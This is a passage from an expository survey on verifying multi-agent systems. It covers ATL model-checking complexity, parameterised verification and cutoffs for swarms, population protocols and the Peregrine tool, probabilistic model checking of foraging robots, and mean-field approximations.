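| Does a coalition have a strategy (ATL)? | polynomial time | EXP-complete |
| Does it have one that uses only its members' current observations? | slightly above NP | P^NEXP-complete |

If a problem is EXP-complete, every algorithm that solves it takes exponential time in the worst case. P^NEXP is believed to be a harder class. A strategy based on observations has to list an action for each observation an agent might make, and a compact description can allow exponentially many observations. Writing down one candidate strategy may therefore take exponential space.

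The encoding that Laroussinie and colleagues analysed, which uses formulas instead of a transition table, lies in between. For the lamp with 20 switches, the checker would have to decide without a table whether ten agents have a joint action that works against every joint action of the other ten. With this encoding, ATL model checking is complete for Δ₃ᴾ, a class two levels above NP in a standard hierarchy of complexity classes.

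Checking richer formulas takes more computation even if the input lists everything. For ATL*, the amount of computation is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011) note in *Reasoning About Strategies* that this bound is exact. For a formula of length n, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is about 4.3 billion when n is 5 and has 309 digits when n is 10.

One of the two exponentials comes from turning the formula into an automaton, as for LTL. That automaton may guess how a computation will continue, but the coalition must act before it knows what the other agents will do later. The guesses therefore have to be removed, which can make the automaton exponentially larger again. Mogavero and colleagues also study Strategy Logic, which can express that one agent has an answer to every strategy of another. Each additional switch between "some strategy" and "every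 strategy" can add another exponential.

Model checking ATL is undecidable when agents have partial information and remember everything they have seen. Alur and colleagues had announced this result based on unpublished work by Yannakakis. Dima and Ţiplea (2011) supplied the missing proof in *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable*.

For any Turing machine, Dima and Ţiplea construct a game in which agents 1 and 2 can avoid an error state forever exactly if the machine never halts. A third agent's choices create many possible histories, which represent the cells of the tape and the separators between them. Agents 1 and 2 each observe only one fact about the current state. Agent 1 can't distinguish the history for a cell from the history for the separator beside it, so it has to act the same way in both. Agent 2 likewise can't distinguish the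 history for that separator from the history for the next cell. To avoid the error, their actions must pass the correct information from each cell to the next. Histories can grow without limit, so the tape can too. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts, none can decide for every such game whether the agents can avoid the error.

The problem becomes decidable again under some restrictions. In *Decidability results for ATL\*, with imperfect information and perfect recall*, Berthon, Maubert and Murano (2018) proved this for systems with hierarchical observation, in which the agents can be ranked so that each observes at least as much as the next. Robots that each see only their own surroundings can't be ranked this way.

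### Why fixed rules are cheaper

Fixing the local rules in advance removes the need to search for a strategy. The algorithm of He and colleagues chooses a candidate strategy, deletes all other actions of the agents concerned, and then runs an ordinary LTL check. If a designer has already written the rules, they are the candidate, so only the deletion and the LTL check remain. The direct check for ATL-Γ deletes actions in the same way.

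Fixed rules also avoid the undecidability. In Dima and Ţiplea's proof, agents' actions can depend on histories of any length. An agent with a local rule can remember only what its own state holds, and it has finitely many states. Checking all computations of a fixed number of such agents therefore always ends, but the problem can become undecidable again when a proof has to cover every number of agents.

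For a compact description, fixing the agents' rules reduces the complexity of the check from EXP-complete or worse to PSPACE-complete. This helps, especially when agents have partial information, but the number of global states stays the same.

### What the shortcuts save

Symbolic model checkers such as NuSMV represent sets of states as formulas and calculate with the formulas, without listing each state. For example, "robot 1 is in the top row" describes a fifth of all global states, which is about 2 × 10²² states for ten robots. *ATL*AS* (2025) presents a model checker for ATL* and compares a symbolic version with one that lists states individually. The symbolic version scaled better with both system size and formula length.

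However, most sets of states have no short description, because there are far more sets than short formulas. A system with 30 yes/no variables has 2³⁰ states, about a billion, and 2 to the power 2³⁰ different sets of states. Most of these sets need a description about as long as a list with one bit for every state. Symbolic methods work well when the rules produce regular sets, but it is hard to know beforehand whether they will.

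Abstraction replaces the model with a smaller one. For example, if two robots follow the alpha algorithm and move at the same time, an abstraction can replace robot 2 with a single bit that records whether any robot is in range of robot 1. If this bit may change freely at each step, the model has 400 states instead of 40,000. The smaller model allows everything the real pair can do and more, so any property that holds on all its computations also holds for the pair.

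But the smaller model also allows a computation in which the bit stays 0 forever. The check then reports that robot 1 may never reconnect, although Dixon and colleagues showed that two robots moving at once always reconnect. To get a useful answer, the designer has to restore some of the details the abstraction removed, such as the distance between the robots. In the worst case, this means restoring the whole original model.

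Partial-order reduction reduces the number of interleavings the checker must try. If two actions have the same combined effect in either order, and the property does not depend on which comes first, the checker needs to try only one order. If all the actions of the three traders are independent in this sense, one order can stand for all 34,650, and the checker visits 13 states instead of 125. If the traders compete for the same shares, their actions aren't independent and the saving disappears. The method also saves nothing in the deterministic networks of Barrett and colleagues, which allow only one order.

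None of these methods can be fast on every system, because such a method could also be used to solve every problem in PSPACE quickly. They exploit regularities that many, but not all, real systems have.

Even a very regular system can remain too large to check exhaustively. Suppose ten identical robots move simultaneously on the 5×5 grid, and the designer wants to know whether one of them always reconnects. The model can keep this robot in a fixed cell, facing north, as Antuña and colleagues did, and treat the other nine as interchangeable. This reduces the number of states from 10²³ to about 3.5 × 10¹⁴. At a million states per second, the check would still take 11 years, and adding an eleventh robot would make it take 12 times as long.

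## Can one proof cover every number of agents?

A rule that works for one number of agents may fail when another agent joins. The alpha algorithm kept two robots in contact when they moved at the same time, but failed with three. *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) gives the example of ten flying robots that hold a formation until an eleventh joins. Swarms rarely keep a fixed size, because robots break down and owners add new ones, so a designer would like a proof that covers every size.

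Parameterised verification tries to prove a property for every number of agents at once. Checking each number in turn will eventually find a failure if there is one, but it cannot prove that the property always holds, because there is always a larger number left to check.

### Why no method works for every system

Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that parameterised verification is undecidable in general. Bertrand, Bouyer and Staquet point out in *Antichains for Concurrent Parameterized Games* (2026) that the 1986 proof needs only a single agent whose description depends on a number n.

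*Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) contains a short proof that uses such a number as a time limit. For any computer program and each n, the proof defines a system that runs the program for at most n steps. The system enters a state called Halt if the program finishes in time, and a state called Loop otherwise. The property to verify is that the system never enters Halt.

For any given n, a checker can test the property by running the program for n steps. But the property holds for every n only if the program never halts, and no algorithm can decide that for all programs. Whether the property holds for every n can therefore be undecidable, even when each n is easy to check.

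Simple agents that run without a time limit cause the same difficulty if there can be any number of them. Esparza (2014), in *Keeping a Crowd Safe*, describes a row of agents in which each agent imitates one cell of a Turing machine's tape, much like the networks in the previous section. A fixed number of agents can imitate only a tape of fixed length, but if the number has no limit, every computation that halts fits in some row. An agent in some row will therefore eventually show "finished" if and only if the machine halts.

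For this to work, each agent has to send messages specifically to its left and right neighbours. The agents therefore need identities, such as numbers from 1 to n, so that agent 7 can address agent 8. Molecules in a solution and the robots in most swarm models have no such numbers.

### Crowds without identities

If agents have no identities, the number of agents in each local state describes the global state completely. Esparza considers whether any size of crowd allows an agent to reach an unsafe state. This safety question is decidable, even if an agent can broadcast a message to all the others.

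The algorithm works backwards from all global states in which at least one agent is in the unsafe state, repeatedly adding the states that can reach the set in one step. These sets are infinite, but if a crowd can reach the unsafe state, the same crowd with extra agents can too, because the original agents can still make the same moves. The program therefore only has to store the smallest crowds that can reach the unsafe state. There are always finitely many of these, and after finitely many rounds no new ones appear.

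The time and memory needed for verification depend on how the agents communicate. If they share a memory that one agent at a time can lock, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed for verification can grow exponentially with the length of the rule. If they communicate by broadcast, the running time can grow faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height.

Verifying systems with broadcasts takes so much computation partly because broadcasts let a group single out one member. Suppose every agent follows the rule "announce yourself and become the leader, unless you hear an announcement first". Since everyone hears the first announcement, there is exactly one leader. Agents that only meet in pairs cannot guarantee this, because whenever one agent makes a move, others in the same state may make the same move straight afterwards.

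### Cutoffs

A cutoff is a number of agents such that checking systems up to that size settles the property for all sizes. Every property trivially has one. If the property fails at some size, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, 1 is a cutoff. The difficulty is computing it. An algorithm that computed a cutoff for every system would solve Apt and Kozen's undecidable problem, so an algorithm can compute cutoffs only for restricted classes of systems.

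One such class consists of agents that can change state only when they see another agent in some particular state. Suppose that each agent has five local states, that all agents start in the same one, and that an agent can stay in any state for any length of time. The designer wants to know whether any agent can ever enter the state "alarm".

Checking five agents is enough. For any run of a larger group, we can list the local states in the order in which agents first occupy them and assign one of the five agents to each. The first agent stays in the starting state. The second moves to the second state and stops there, then the third moves to the third state, and so on. Each agent only needs to see states earlier on the list, and another agent is already waiting in each of those. So a larger group cannot reach anything that five agents cannot. Neither can a smaller group, because five agents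 can copy its run while the extra agents wait.

The argument fails if an agent can react to the absence of others. Under the rule "sound the alarm if nobody is at the door", the agent waiting at the door would change what the others do.

*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2013) develops a cutoff technique for identical agents whose actions each involve either one agent alone or all the agents together. The formulas cannot contain the operator "next", because it can be used to count the agents, which makes the problem undecidable again.

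A formula can use "next", written X, to count steps. Suppose the agents switch on one at a time and, once all are on, finish together in a single step. Three agents can finish after four steps, but four agents need at least five. The formula XXXX ¬finished, which means "not finished after four steps", is therefore true for groups of four or more and false for smaller ones. Without "next", a formula can say that the agents eventually finish, but not how many steps they take.

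### Properties that appear only in large groups

In their 2015 paper, Kouvaros and Lomuscio criticise such cutoff methods for covering only systems that behave in essentially the same way at every size. A flock or swarm may need a minimum number of members before it shows the intended behaviour. Kouvaros and Lomuscio therefore look for an emergence threshold, a number such that the property holds in every system with at least that many agents. The formula about finishing after four steps has an emergence threshold of 4.

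The robots move on a square grid that wraps around, and all act at the same time. A single template describes every robot, listing the local states and the actions available in each. A local state consists of a cell and some internal information. A robot's next state depends on its own state and action, the environment, and the set of actions that robots within range perform.

The procedure takes a template and a formula and has four steps:

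1. Build an abstract model. A formula about every pair of robots can be tested on any two of them, because all robots are alike. The model records the exact local states of these two. For all the others, it records which local states are occupied but not by how many robots. One finite model can then stand for swarms of every size.
2. Prune the model. The program unfolds all possible courses of events into a tree, and cuts off a branch when the same cycle has repeated often enough. How often depends on how deeply the formula nests its temporal operators, because a formula with little nesting cannot distinguish between large numbers of repetitions.
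3. Count the robots. For each branch, the program adds up how many robots are needed to carry it out. The largest of these totals, plus the two robots recorded exactly, is the size t.
4. Check the formula on an ordinary model with t robots.

Pruning has to come before counting, because a cycle that repeats forever in the tree can make the count infinite. Suppose that at every step one robot leaves the nest while at least one stays behind. The first step needs two robots, and each repetition needs one more, because a robot that stayed behind now has to leave and another has to stay.

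Kouvaros and Lomuscio prove that the formula is either true for all swarms of t or more robots or false for all of them. If the final check returns "true", t is an emergence threshold. If it returns "false", no threshold exists, because the property also fails at every larger size.

The procedure therefore always gives an answer, although the general problem is undecidable. The difference is that these robots react only to the set of actions around them. Any robot could have a double that occupies the same cell, has the same internal state and does the same thing, and no robot could detect it. Robots that cannot tell one neighbour from several identical ones cannot imitate a tape of unlimited length. The problem would still be decidable if it covered all swarms instead of only large ones, because once t is known, a designer could check each smaller size separately.

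### The Beta algorithm with any number of robots

Kouvaros and Lomuscio demonstrate the procedure on a simplified version of Nembrini's Beta algorithm, which was designed to repair the alpha algorithm. A robot counts another as lost if it was in range one step earlier and no longer is. Each robot then follows these rules:

- If, for at least one lost robot, fewer than β of your neighbours still have it in range, turn 180 degrees.
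- Otherwise, if your number of neighbours has increased, turn 90 degrees in a random direction.
- If neither applies, move forward one cell.

The arena has 5×5 cells, the radio reaches one cell, and β is 0. The property is that every robot knows it will eventually be connected to every other robot forever, directly or through a chain of neighbours. Kouvaros and Lomuscio calculate a threshold of 16 and state that a model checker would return "false" for 16 robots. They conclude that this is not an emergent property of the Beta algorithm.

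The words "every robot knows" don't affect the verdict. If the robots are sure to reach a lasting cluster from every starting arrangement, they are also sure to reach one from every later state, so a robot knows the cluster will form even if it cannot tell which of these states it is in.

The choice of β is more serious. With β = 0, the first rule as printed never applies, because a robot can't have fewer than zero neighbours, so nothing makes a robot turn back. Kouvaros and Lomuscio published the full encoding separately, and a reader would need to check whether it contains the same condition before relying on the verdict.

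If the robots may start anywhere, the verdict is also easy to reach by hand for any β. When some robots start in column 0 and the rest in column 2, all facing north, no robot ever gains or loses a neighbour, so they all move forward forever and the two groups never meet. Because the framework lets each robot's starting state vary independently, a designer can rule out such starts only by confining all robots to a few cells close together.

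For larger swarms, the refutation depends on letting robots share cells. The model has to allow this, because otherwise the arena could hold no more than 25 robots. But if each cell could hold only one robot, as in the model of Dixon and colleagues, a swarm of 18 or more could never be separated. Cutting off a single robot requires eight empty cells around it, which leaves 16 cells for the others, and every other way of splitting the swarm also requires at least eight empty cells. The property would therefore hold for all sizes from 18 to 25, whereas the published result is that it fails for all sizes from 16 upwards.

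The procedure covers any number of robots in a given arena. However, a designer would normally give a larger swarm more space, and a larger arena changes the template and requires a new calculation.

The final check can also be very large. Sixteen robots on this grid have about 10¹⁹ global states, even if the model records only cells and directions and treats the robots as interchangeable. Kouvaros and Lomuscio do not report running the check and leave a software implementation of the procedure to future work. A threshold removes the need to check infinitely many sizes, but the one remaining size may be too large to check.

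### When it matters how many agents there are

Verification is much easier when it records only which local states are occupied, not how many agents are in each. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (Eichler, Jacobs and Weil-Kennedy, 2024) gives a general condition under which this simplification is exact for safety properties. Roughly, adding agents to local states that are already occupied must not change which local states can be occupied next. The condition holds for agents that only react to seeing others, agents that send broadcasts which any receiver may miss, and agents that read and write shared variables without locks.

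This condition fails when agents meet in pairs and both change state. If an agent in state A meets one in state B and both leave their states, whether A is still occupied depends on how many agents were in A before. Some rules exist to compare such numbers. For example, agents voting three to two occupy the same local states as agents voting two to three, but the results should differ.

Population protocols are rules of this sort. Angluin and colleagues introduced them in 2004 to model networks of tiny mobile sensors, but the protocols also describe chemical reactions, with molecules as the agents. The agents have no identities and only a few states. They meet in random pairs, and both may change state at each meeting. Each state stands for a yes-or-no answer to a question about the starting population, such as whether at least as many agents began in state B as in state A. A protocol is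 correct if, for every starting population, all agents eventually reach the right answer and keep it.

### Three against two

Blondin, Esparza and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Population Protocols*, use a majority protocol with four local states as their running example. All agents start in A or B, the active states. The passive states a and b stand for the same answers as A and B, but with less influence. Four kinds of meeting have an effect:

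- A and B become a and b.
- A and b become A and a.
- B and a become B and b.
- b and a become b and b.

In the first kind of meeting, two opposing votes cancel each other out. In the next two, an active agent converts a passive one. The last kind is there for ties, which B is supposed to win. One possible run with three agents in A and two in B goes as follows:

| Meeting | A | B | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
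| Start | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b and a | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| A and b | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| A and b | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| A and b | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

After the third meeting, three of the five agents give the wrong answer. The remaining A then converts them one by one, and in the last row no further meeting has any effect.

The tie-break can undo this progress. After the fifth row, b could meet a and turn it back into b, and the two kinds of meeting could alternate forever. Every agent can take part infinitely often in such a run, so the earlier definition of fairness does not exclude it. Population protocols need a stronger condition under which any global state that is reachable from infinitely many points in a run must occur infinitely often. Random meetings satisfy this condition with probability 1.

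The protocol works for every number of agents, and proving this doesn't require listing the global states. The number of As minus the number of Bs never changes, because only cancellation changes either number, and it removes one of each. If the As started in the majority, the Bs therefore run out first and at least one A remains. From then on, the remaining As can always convert all the remaining bs, so with probability 1 they eventually do. If the Bs started in the majority, the remaining Bs convert every a in the same way. In a tie, all the As and Bs cancel. The last cancellation leaves at least one b, and no A is left to convert it, so b spreads to every agent.

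### The cost of proving a protocol correct

People found this proof by thinking about one protocol. Esparza (2021) writes in *Population Protocols* that first designs are hardly ever correct, so a general method would be valuable. In 2015, he and his colleagues proved that it is decidable whether a population protocol is correct for every starting population, and that this problem is as hard as the reachability problem for Petri nets.

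A Petri net has places that hold tokens, and transitions that remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. In a population protocol, the local states are the places and the agents are the tokens. When an agent in state A meets one in state B, a transition removes one token from each of A and B and adds one to each of a and b. The reachability problem is to decide whether a net that starts with one given distribution of tokens can reach another given distribution exactly.

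This is much harder than the safety question about crowds because it requires an exact match. Extra agents could never remove a danger there, so the smallest dangerous crowds were enough to identify all the others. But agreement on A requires no agents in B or b, so a single extra agent can break it.

Petri-net reachability is Ackermann-complete, a term that refers to the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every tower of exponentials of fixed height. In the function's usual two-argument form, its value for the inputs 4 and 2 already has 19,729 digits. A method that works for every population protocol can therefore take extremely long in the worst case, even though the answer always exists.

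### Protocols that are easier to check

Blondin and colleagues looked for a class of protocols that is easy to check but can still compute everything that population protocols can. Their "strongly silent" protocols meet two conditions. The first is that the kinds of meeting can be divided into layers, so that changes within a layer always end and a later layer can never restart an earlier one. In the majority protocol, the first layer contains cancellation and the meetings that turn agents towards A, and the second contains the meetings that turn agents towards b.

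The second condition is that all final states the agents might reach from the same starting population must give the same answer. Calculating exactly which states are reachable would be as hard as the reachability problem for Petri nets, so Blondin and colleagues approximate reachability with linear equations. For each local state, the final number of agents must equal the initial number plus arrivals minus departures.

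These equations alone allow some states that the agents cannot reach. For example, starting from one A and one B, they permit a final state with two agents in a. The counts add up if A meets B once and A meets b once, but the second meeting is impossible because the first removes the only A. Both kinds of meeting leave at least one agent in A or b, so an extra condition excludes this case by requiring that A and b are not both empty afterwards. The approximation still includes some unreachable states, but it also includes every reachable one, so if all the states it includes give the same answer, the reachable ones do too.

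Testing both conditions means solving one problem in NP and one in coNP. This is far less complex than an Ackermann-complete problem, although known methods can still take exponential time. A correct protocol may fall outside the class, so failing the test does not show that a protocol is incorrect.

The tool Peregrine performs the test. Blondin and colleagues used it to prove that the agents always agree on a single answer, whatever the starting population:

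| Protocol | Local states | Kinds of meeting with an effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 | 4 | 0.1 s |
| Remainder after division by 20 | 22 | 230 | 2.8 s |
| Remainder after division by 70 | 72 | 2,555 | 3,177 s |
| At least 50 agents | 51 | 99 | 12 s |
| At least 325 agents | 326 | 649 | 3,471 s |

Earlier tools had checked protocols with at most nine local states, and only for a limited number of starting populations. Agents can agree on a wrong answer, so Blondin and colleagues separately tested whether the answer was right. The test succeeded for every protocol in the table except division by 70, where it exceeded the one-hour limit.

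A later version, Peregrine 2.0, produces proofs that resemble the one for the majority protocol. Such a proof consists of stages, and no meeting can take the agents out of a stage they have entered. Each stage comes with a number that the agents can always reduce until they enter the next one. If A has the majority, there are three stages:

1. There are more As than Bs. The number of active agents falls with each cancellation.
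2. There are no Bs, but at least one A. The number of bs can always be reduced by conversion, even though it sometimes rises.
3. There are no Bs and no bs, so all agents agree on A.

Esparza and his colleagues proved that every correct protocol has a proof of this type that can be written in Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but without multiplication. Truth in this theory is decidable, so a program can check the finished proof independently of the tool that found it. Finding a proof is harder, and Peregrine 2.0 relies partly on rules of thumb. It can handle protocols with up to dozens of local states and thousands of kinds of meeting.

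### Observing instead of exchanging

A designer can also reduce the cost by changing how agents interact. In an immediate observation protocol, one agent sees the state of another and reacts, while the other stays as it is and may not notice. Esparza, Jaax and colleagues (2021), in *The Complexity of Verifying Population Protocols*, compared this with other forms of interaction:

| Interaction | Correct for one starting population? | Correct for all? |
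|---|---|---|
| One agent observes another immediately | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| One agent observes another after a delay | Π₂ᴾ-complete | Π₂ᴾ-complete |
| A sender changes state and a receiver reacts immediately | PSPACE-complete | at least as hard as Petri-net reachability |
| Both agents react to each other immediately | PSPACE-complete | as hard as Petri-net reachability |

Π₂ᴾ is a complexity class one level above NP and coNP. For both kinds of observation, proving a protocol correct for infinitely many starting populations is no harder, in terms of these classes, than proving it correct for one. The reason is similar to that for the cutoff of five agents. If one agent can make a move after observing another, every agent in the same state as the first can make it too.

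Systems whose agents only observe each other are easier to verify, but they can compute less. The agents can find out whether at least five of them started in state A, but not whether more started in A than in B. That comparison requires two agents to cancel each other's votes, which means both must change state.

### Labels and shared counters

Small additions to anonymous agents can make verification undecidable again. *Verification of Population Protocols with Unordered Data* (van Bergerem, Guttenberg and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that each carry a fixed label from an unlimited supply and can tell, when they meet, whether their labels are equal. No algorithm can decide for all such protocols whether the agents always agree on an answer. Labels that agents can compare restore some of the power of identities, which Esparza's tape also relied on. If the agents only observe one another,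 the problem becomes decidable and needs at most exponential memory.

Shared counters can also make verification undecidable. In *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters*, Roupin (2026) considers any number of identical processes that can increase or decrease shared counters, all of which start at zero. Roupin asks whether, for some number of processes, at least one can reach a given final state, and whether all of them can end there together. Both questions are undecidable if the processes can test whether a counter is zero, unless there is only one counter.

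Without zero-tests, Roupin's algorithms answer both questions in polynomial time. The same problem is EXPSPACE-complete for a single process. Leaving the number of processes open makes it easier because extra processes can supply the counter increments that a single process would have to make itself. This advantage depends on the starting values. If a counter may start at 1, the first process to decrease it can separate itself from the rest and then behave like a single process, which raises the complexity again.

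### An unknown number of opponents

The checks so far assume that all agents follow the rule. The logic ATL can express that a coalition can achieve its goal whatever the outsiders do, but only for a fixed number of outsiders. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) extends ATL with statements like "n agents under our control can ensure the goal against any m others". The numbers n and m can be variables, and agents may join or leave at every step. Only the number of agents choosing each action matters, so the model checker can translate the question into Presburger arithmetic.

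One example is a fortress with three entrances, which falls only if attackers overpower all three. For each entrance, a certain number of defenders is enough to hold it against any attack. A commander who can fully defend one entrance can therefore hold the fortress forever, however many attackers arrive.

Bertrand and colleagues study games in which an agent doesn't know how many opponents it faces but can learn about the number while playing. For example, an action might lead to one position if there are at most two opponents and to a different one if there are more. From the position it reaches, the agent knows which is the case and can choose its later moves to suit. The agent needs a strategy that reaches its goal against any number of opponents, even if they cooperate.

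Earlier work showed that deciding whether such a strategy exists is PSPACE-complete. The algorithms of Bertrand and colleagues also calculate the least the agent must know about the number of opponents to win from each position. In tests on games with up to 126 positions, these algorithms solved cases with thousands of combinations of position and knowledge in less than five minutes. The older algorithm was faster on artificial games that the agent could win, but it ran out of time much earlier on games derived from logical formulas.

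## Can probabilities and sampling replace an exhaustive check?

An exhaustive check rejects a rule if a single computation fails, even one as unlikely as ten ants all choosing the long route first. A designer may accept a failure this rare and ask instead how likely the group is to reach its goal.

Answering that question requires a model with probabilities. A Markov chain is a transition system in which every arrow carries a probability, the arrows leaving each state add up to 1, and the next state depends only on the current one. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes the behaviour of such chains. The formula P≥0.9 [F p] means that p eventually holds with probability at least 0.9, and replacing F with F≤180 means that p must hold within 180 steps. A model checker can also calculate the probability itself, using the query P=? [F p].

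Suppose that in each round of the example with two agents that copy each other, agent 1 acts alone, agent 2 acts alone or both act, each with probability 1/3. Let x be the probability that they eventually agree, starting from disagreement. They agree in the first round if only one of them acts, which has probability 2/3, and otherwise still disagree, so x = 2/3 + x/3, which gives x = 1. The average number of rounds until they agree, r, satisfies r = 1 + r/3, so r = 1.5. A probabilistic model checker sets up one such equation for each state and solves them together. The rule that failed the ordinary check now succeeds with probability 1, because the computation in which both agents act together forever has probability 0.

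This result depends on the assumed probabilities of one third. A designer who cannot assign probabilities to some choices, such as the order in which agents act, can use a Markov decision process, which leaves those probabilities unspecified. The model checker then calculates the lowest and highest probabilities over all ways of making these choices. For the copying pair under an unknown scheduler, the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

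### Counting the robots in each mode

Adding probabilities does not reduce the number of global states. In *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Behaviours*, Konur, Dixon and Fisher reduced that number for a swarm of foraging robots by recording only how many robots are in each mode. They extended the study in a 2012 journal article, *Analysing Robot Swarm Behaviour via Probabilistic Model Checking*.

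Each robot is always in one of five modes: searching for food, grabbing an item it has found, depositing the item at the nest, returning home without food, or resting. At each step, a searching robot finds food with a fixed probability. A grabbing robot succeeds with probability 0.8 and loses sight of the food with probability 0.1. A robot that has searched or tried to grab for 50 seconds gives up and returns home. Searching and grabbing use 50 units of energy per step, returning home uses 4, and resting uses 2, while each delivered item adds 250.

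If a model tracks every robot separately, n robots have 5ⁿ combinations of modes. If it only counts the robots in each mode, there are (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)/24 combinations:

| Robots | Tracking each robot | Counting robots per mode |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 million | 1,001 |
| 100 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ | 4.6 million |
| 500 | about 3 × 10³⁴⁹ | 2.7 billion |

The saving shrinks as the number of modes grows. The model leaves out how robots avoid each other, and Dixon, in *Verifying Properties of Robot Swarms*, suggests adding an avoidance mode for every mode except resting. With the resulting nine modes, 100 robots would have about 350 billion combinations instead of 4.6 million. Even the original five modes would give more than 10⁸⁹ combinations if the counters also recorded how many of up to 50 steps each robot had spent in its current mode.

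Counting also discards the robots' identities and positions. The model can show that ten robots are searching, but not whether robot 7 ever finds food or whether all ten are searching the same corner. Identities don't matter for a property of a whole swarm of identical robots, but losing positions is more serious because robots in the same corner compete for the same food and get in each other's way. The survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) notes that earlier Markov-chain models of aggregation also predicted the probability that a swarm would gather without recording where any robot was.

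Konur and colleagues used the model checker PRISM to calculate the probability that the swarm's energy stays at or above its initial level from 2,000 to 10,000 seconds. They let the number of robots range from 100 to 500 and the probability of finding food range from 0 to 1, and PRISM returned a probability of 0.59.

The 0.59 seems to be the share of settings under which the swarm maintains its energy, not the chance that a given swarm succeeds, because robots in this model do not change modes at random. Equations calculate how many robots should change mode at each step and round the result to a whole number, so a swarm with given settings follows a single course. This interpretation fits the simulations by Konur and colleagues, in which a swarm of 100 gained energy when the probability of finding food was above 0.5 and lost energy when it was below.

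Rounding can also distort the result. Suppose ten robots are searching and each finds food with probability 0.04 per step. The average number of finds per step is 0.4, which rounds to 0, so no robot in the model ever finds food. In a real swarm, at least one robot would find some in about a third of the steps.

Gainer, Dixon and Hustadt kept both the random moves and a simple form of position in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Ant-Based Positionless Swarming*. In their scenario, small flying vehicles search for a person in a disaster area and form a chain of radio relays back to the base. They fly outwards through a branching grid of positions 100 metres apart. The first vehicle to reach an empty position stays there as a relay. Later ones fly on to the left or right, preferring the branch with more virtual scent. A relay flies back to the base when its scent runs out.

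The model uses counters for each position, five levels of scent and time steps of ten seconds. If several vehicles return from the same position, it calculates the probability of each way they can split between the two paths. Even so, PRISM could exhaustively check only swarms of five, six and seven vehicles on a computer with 196 GB of memory, because eight vehicles produced too many states. Gainer and colleagues had already simplified the model by launching a vehicle at every step, since leaving open whether the next one took off after one step or two made the model too large.

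For the swarms it can handle, such a model can be used to calculate times as well as probabilities of success. Gainer and colleagues attached a "reward" of 1 to every state to calculate how long a swarm needs on average to reach a person at each position. These averages help to plan for battery life.

### Replacing a large group with an equation

For very large groups, a model can replace the counters with the fraction of agents in each state, which is called the mean-field approximation. When one agent in a million changes state, the fraction barely changes, so a smooth curve can approximate the many small random steps.

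Suppose every agent is either idle or active, and a fraction x of N agents is active. During a short time dt, each active agent stops with probability β dt. Idle agents become active by meeting active ones, with probability αx dt. There are N(1 − x) idle agents and Nx active ones, so on average αx · N(1 − x) dt agents start and β · Nx dt agents stop. Dividing the difference by N and by dt gives

dx/dt = αx(1 − x) − βx.

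With α = 2 and β = 1, the right-hand side is x(1 − 2x). The active fraction rises when it is below one half and falls when it is above, so it settles at one half from any starting value above zero.

The derivation treats x as a fixed number, but in a real group x is random. If m is the average of x, the average of x(1 − x) is m(1 − m) minus the variance of x, which the equation ignores. Lerman and colleagues, who derive such equations for groups of robots, consider this well justified if the probability distribution has a single sharp peak. The distribution usually has such a peak in large groups of fairly independent agents.

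A limit theorem makes this precise. As Bortolussi and Hillston (2012), in *Fluid Model Checking*, state it, the theorem has three main conditions:

- Each transition involves a fixed number of agents, however large the group is.
- As N grows, the transition rates, divided by N, approach functions of the fractions that are bounded and Lipschitz continuous. This means that a small change in the fractions changes a rate at most in proportion.
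- The fractions at the start approach a fixed value.

Then, for any time limit T and tolerance ε, the probability approaches 0 as N grows that the real fractions ever differ from the equation's solution by more than ε before time T. A rule such as "become active if more than half of the group is active" violates the second condition, because the rate jumps at one half.

The theorem gives no guarantee for a particular N or for unlimited time, as the example shows. If all the active agents happen to stop, none are left to restart the others, and activity ends for good. This eventually happens in every finite group, although the equation predicts that half the agents stay active forever. When half the agents are active at the start, the average time until activity ends, calculated from the rates, is about 13 time units for a group of ten and more than 100 million for a group of 100. The equation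 is therefore a good guide to the group of 100 for any practical period, but a poor one to the group of ten after the first few time units.

A correction can make the mean-field approximation more useful for small groups. *A refined mean field approximation of synchronous discrete-time population models* (2018) adds a term proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of agents, and compares the result with exact averages for 10 and 30 agents. In a case where the solution returns quickly to equilibrium after any small disturbance, the corrected values were very accurate at all times. In a borderline case without this property, the corrected values stopped being usable after 7 steps for 10 agents and after 12 steps for 30.

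Equations are sometimes accurate even for small groups. Lerman and colleagues cite a model of how ants divide tasks, in which the equation agreed with the exact probabilities for as few as ten ants, and simulations of 16 to 24 robots that matched an equation.

If the equation has several stable states, its solution settles in one and stays there. A real group follows the equation for a limited time, but it can later move by chance from near one stable state to near another. *Large-time behavior of finite-state mean-field systems with multi-classes* (2021) calls this metastability. For example, if ants prefer the route with more scent, the equation may predict that a colony on the long route never leaves it, while a real colony occasionally switches.

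The equation also does not show how a group divides its time between such states in the long run. According to *Mean-Field approximation and Quasi-Equilibrium reduction of Markov Population Models* (2014), when the equation's solutions can settle only at equilibria, the only general conclusion is that large groups end up near some of them. In the example of idle and active agents, the equilibria are 0 and one half, and every finite group ends up at 0, although that equilibrium is unstable.

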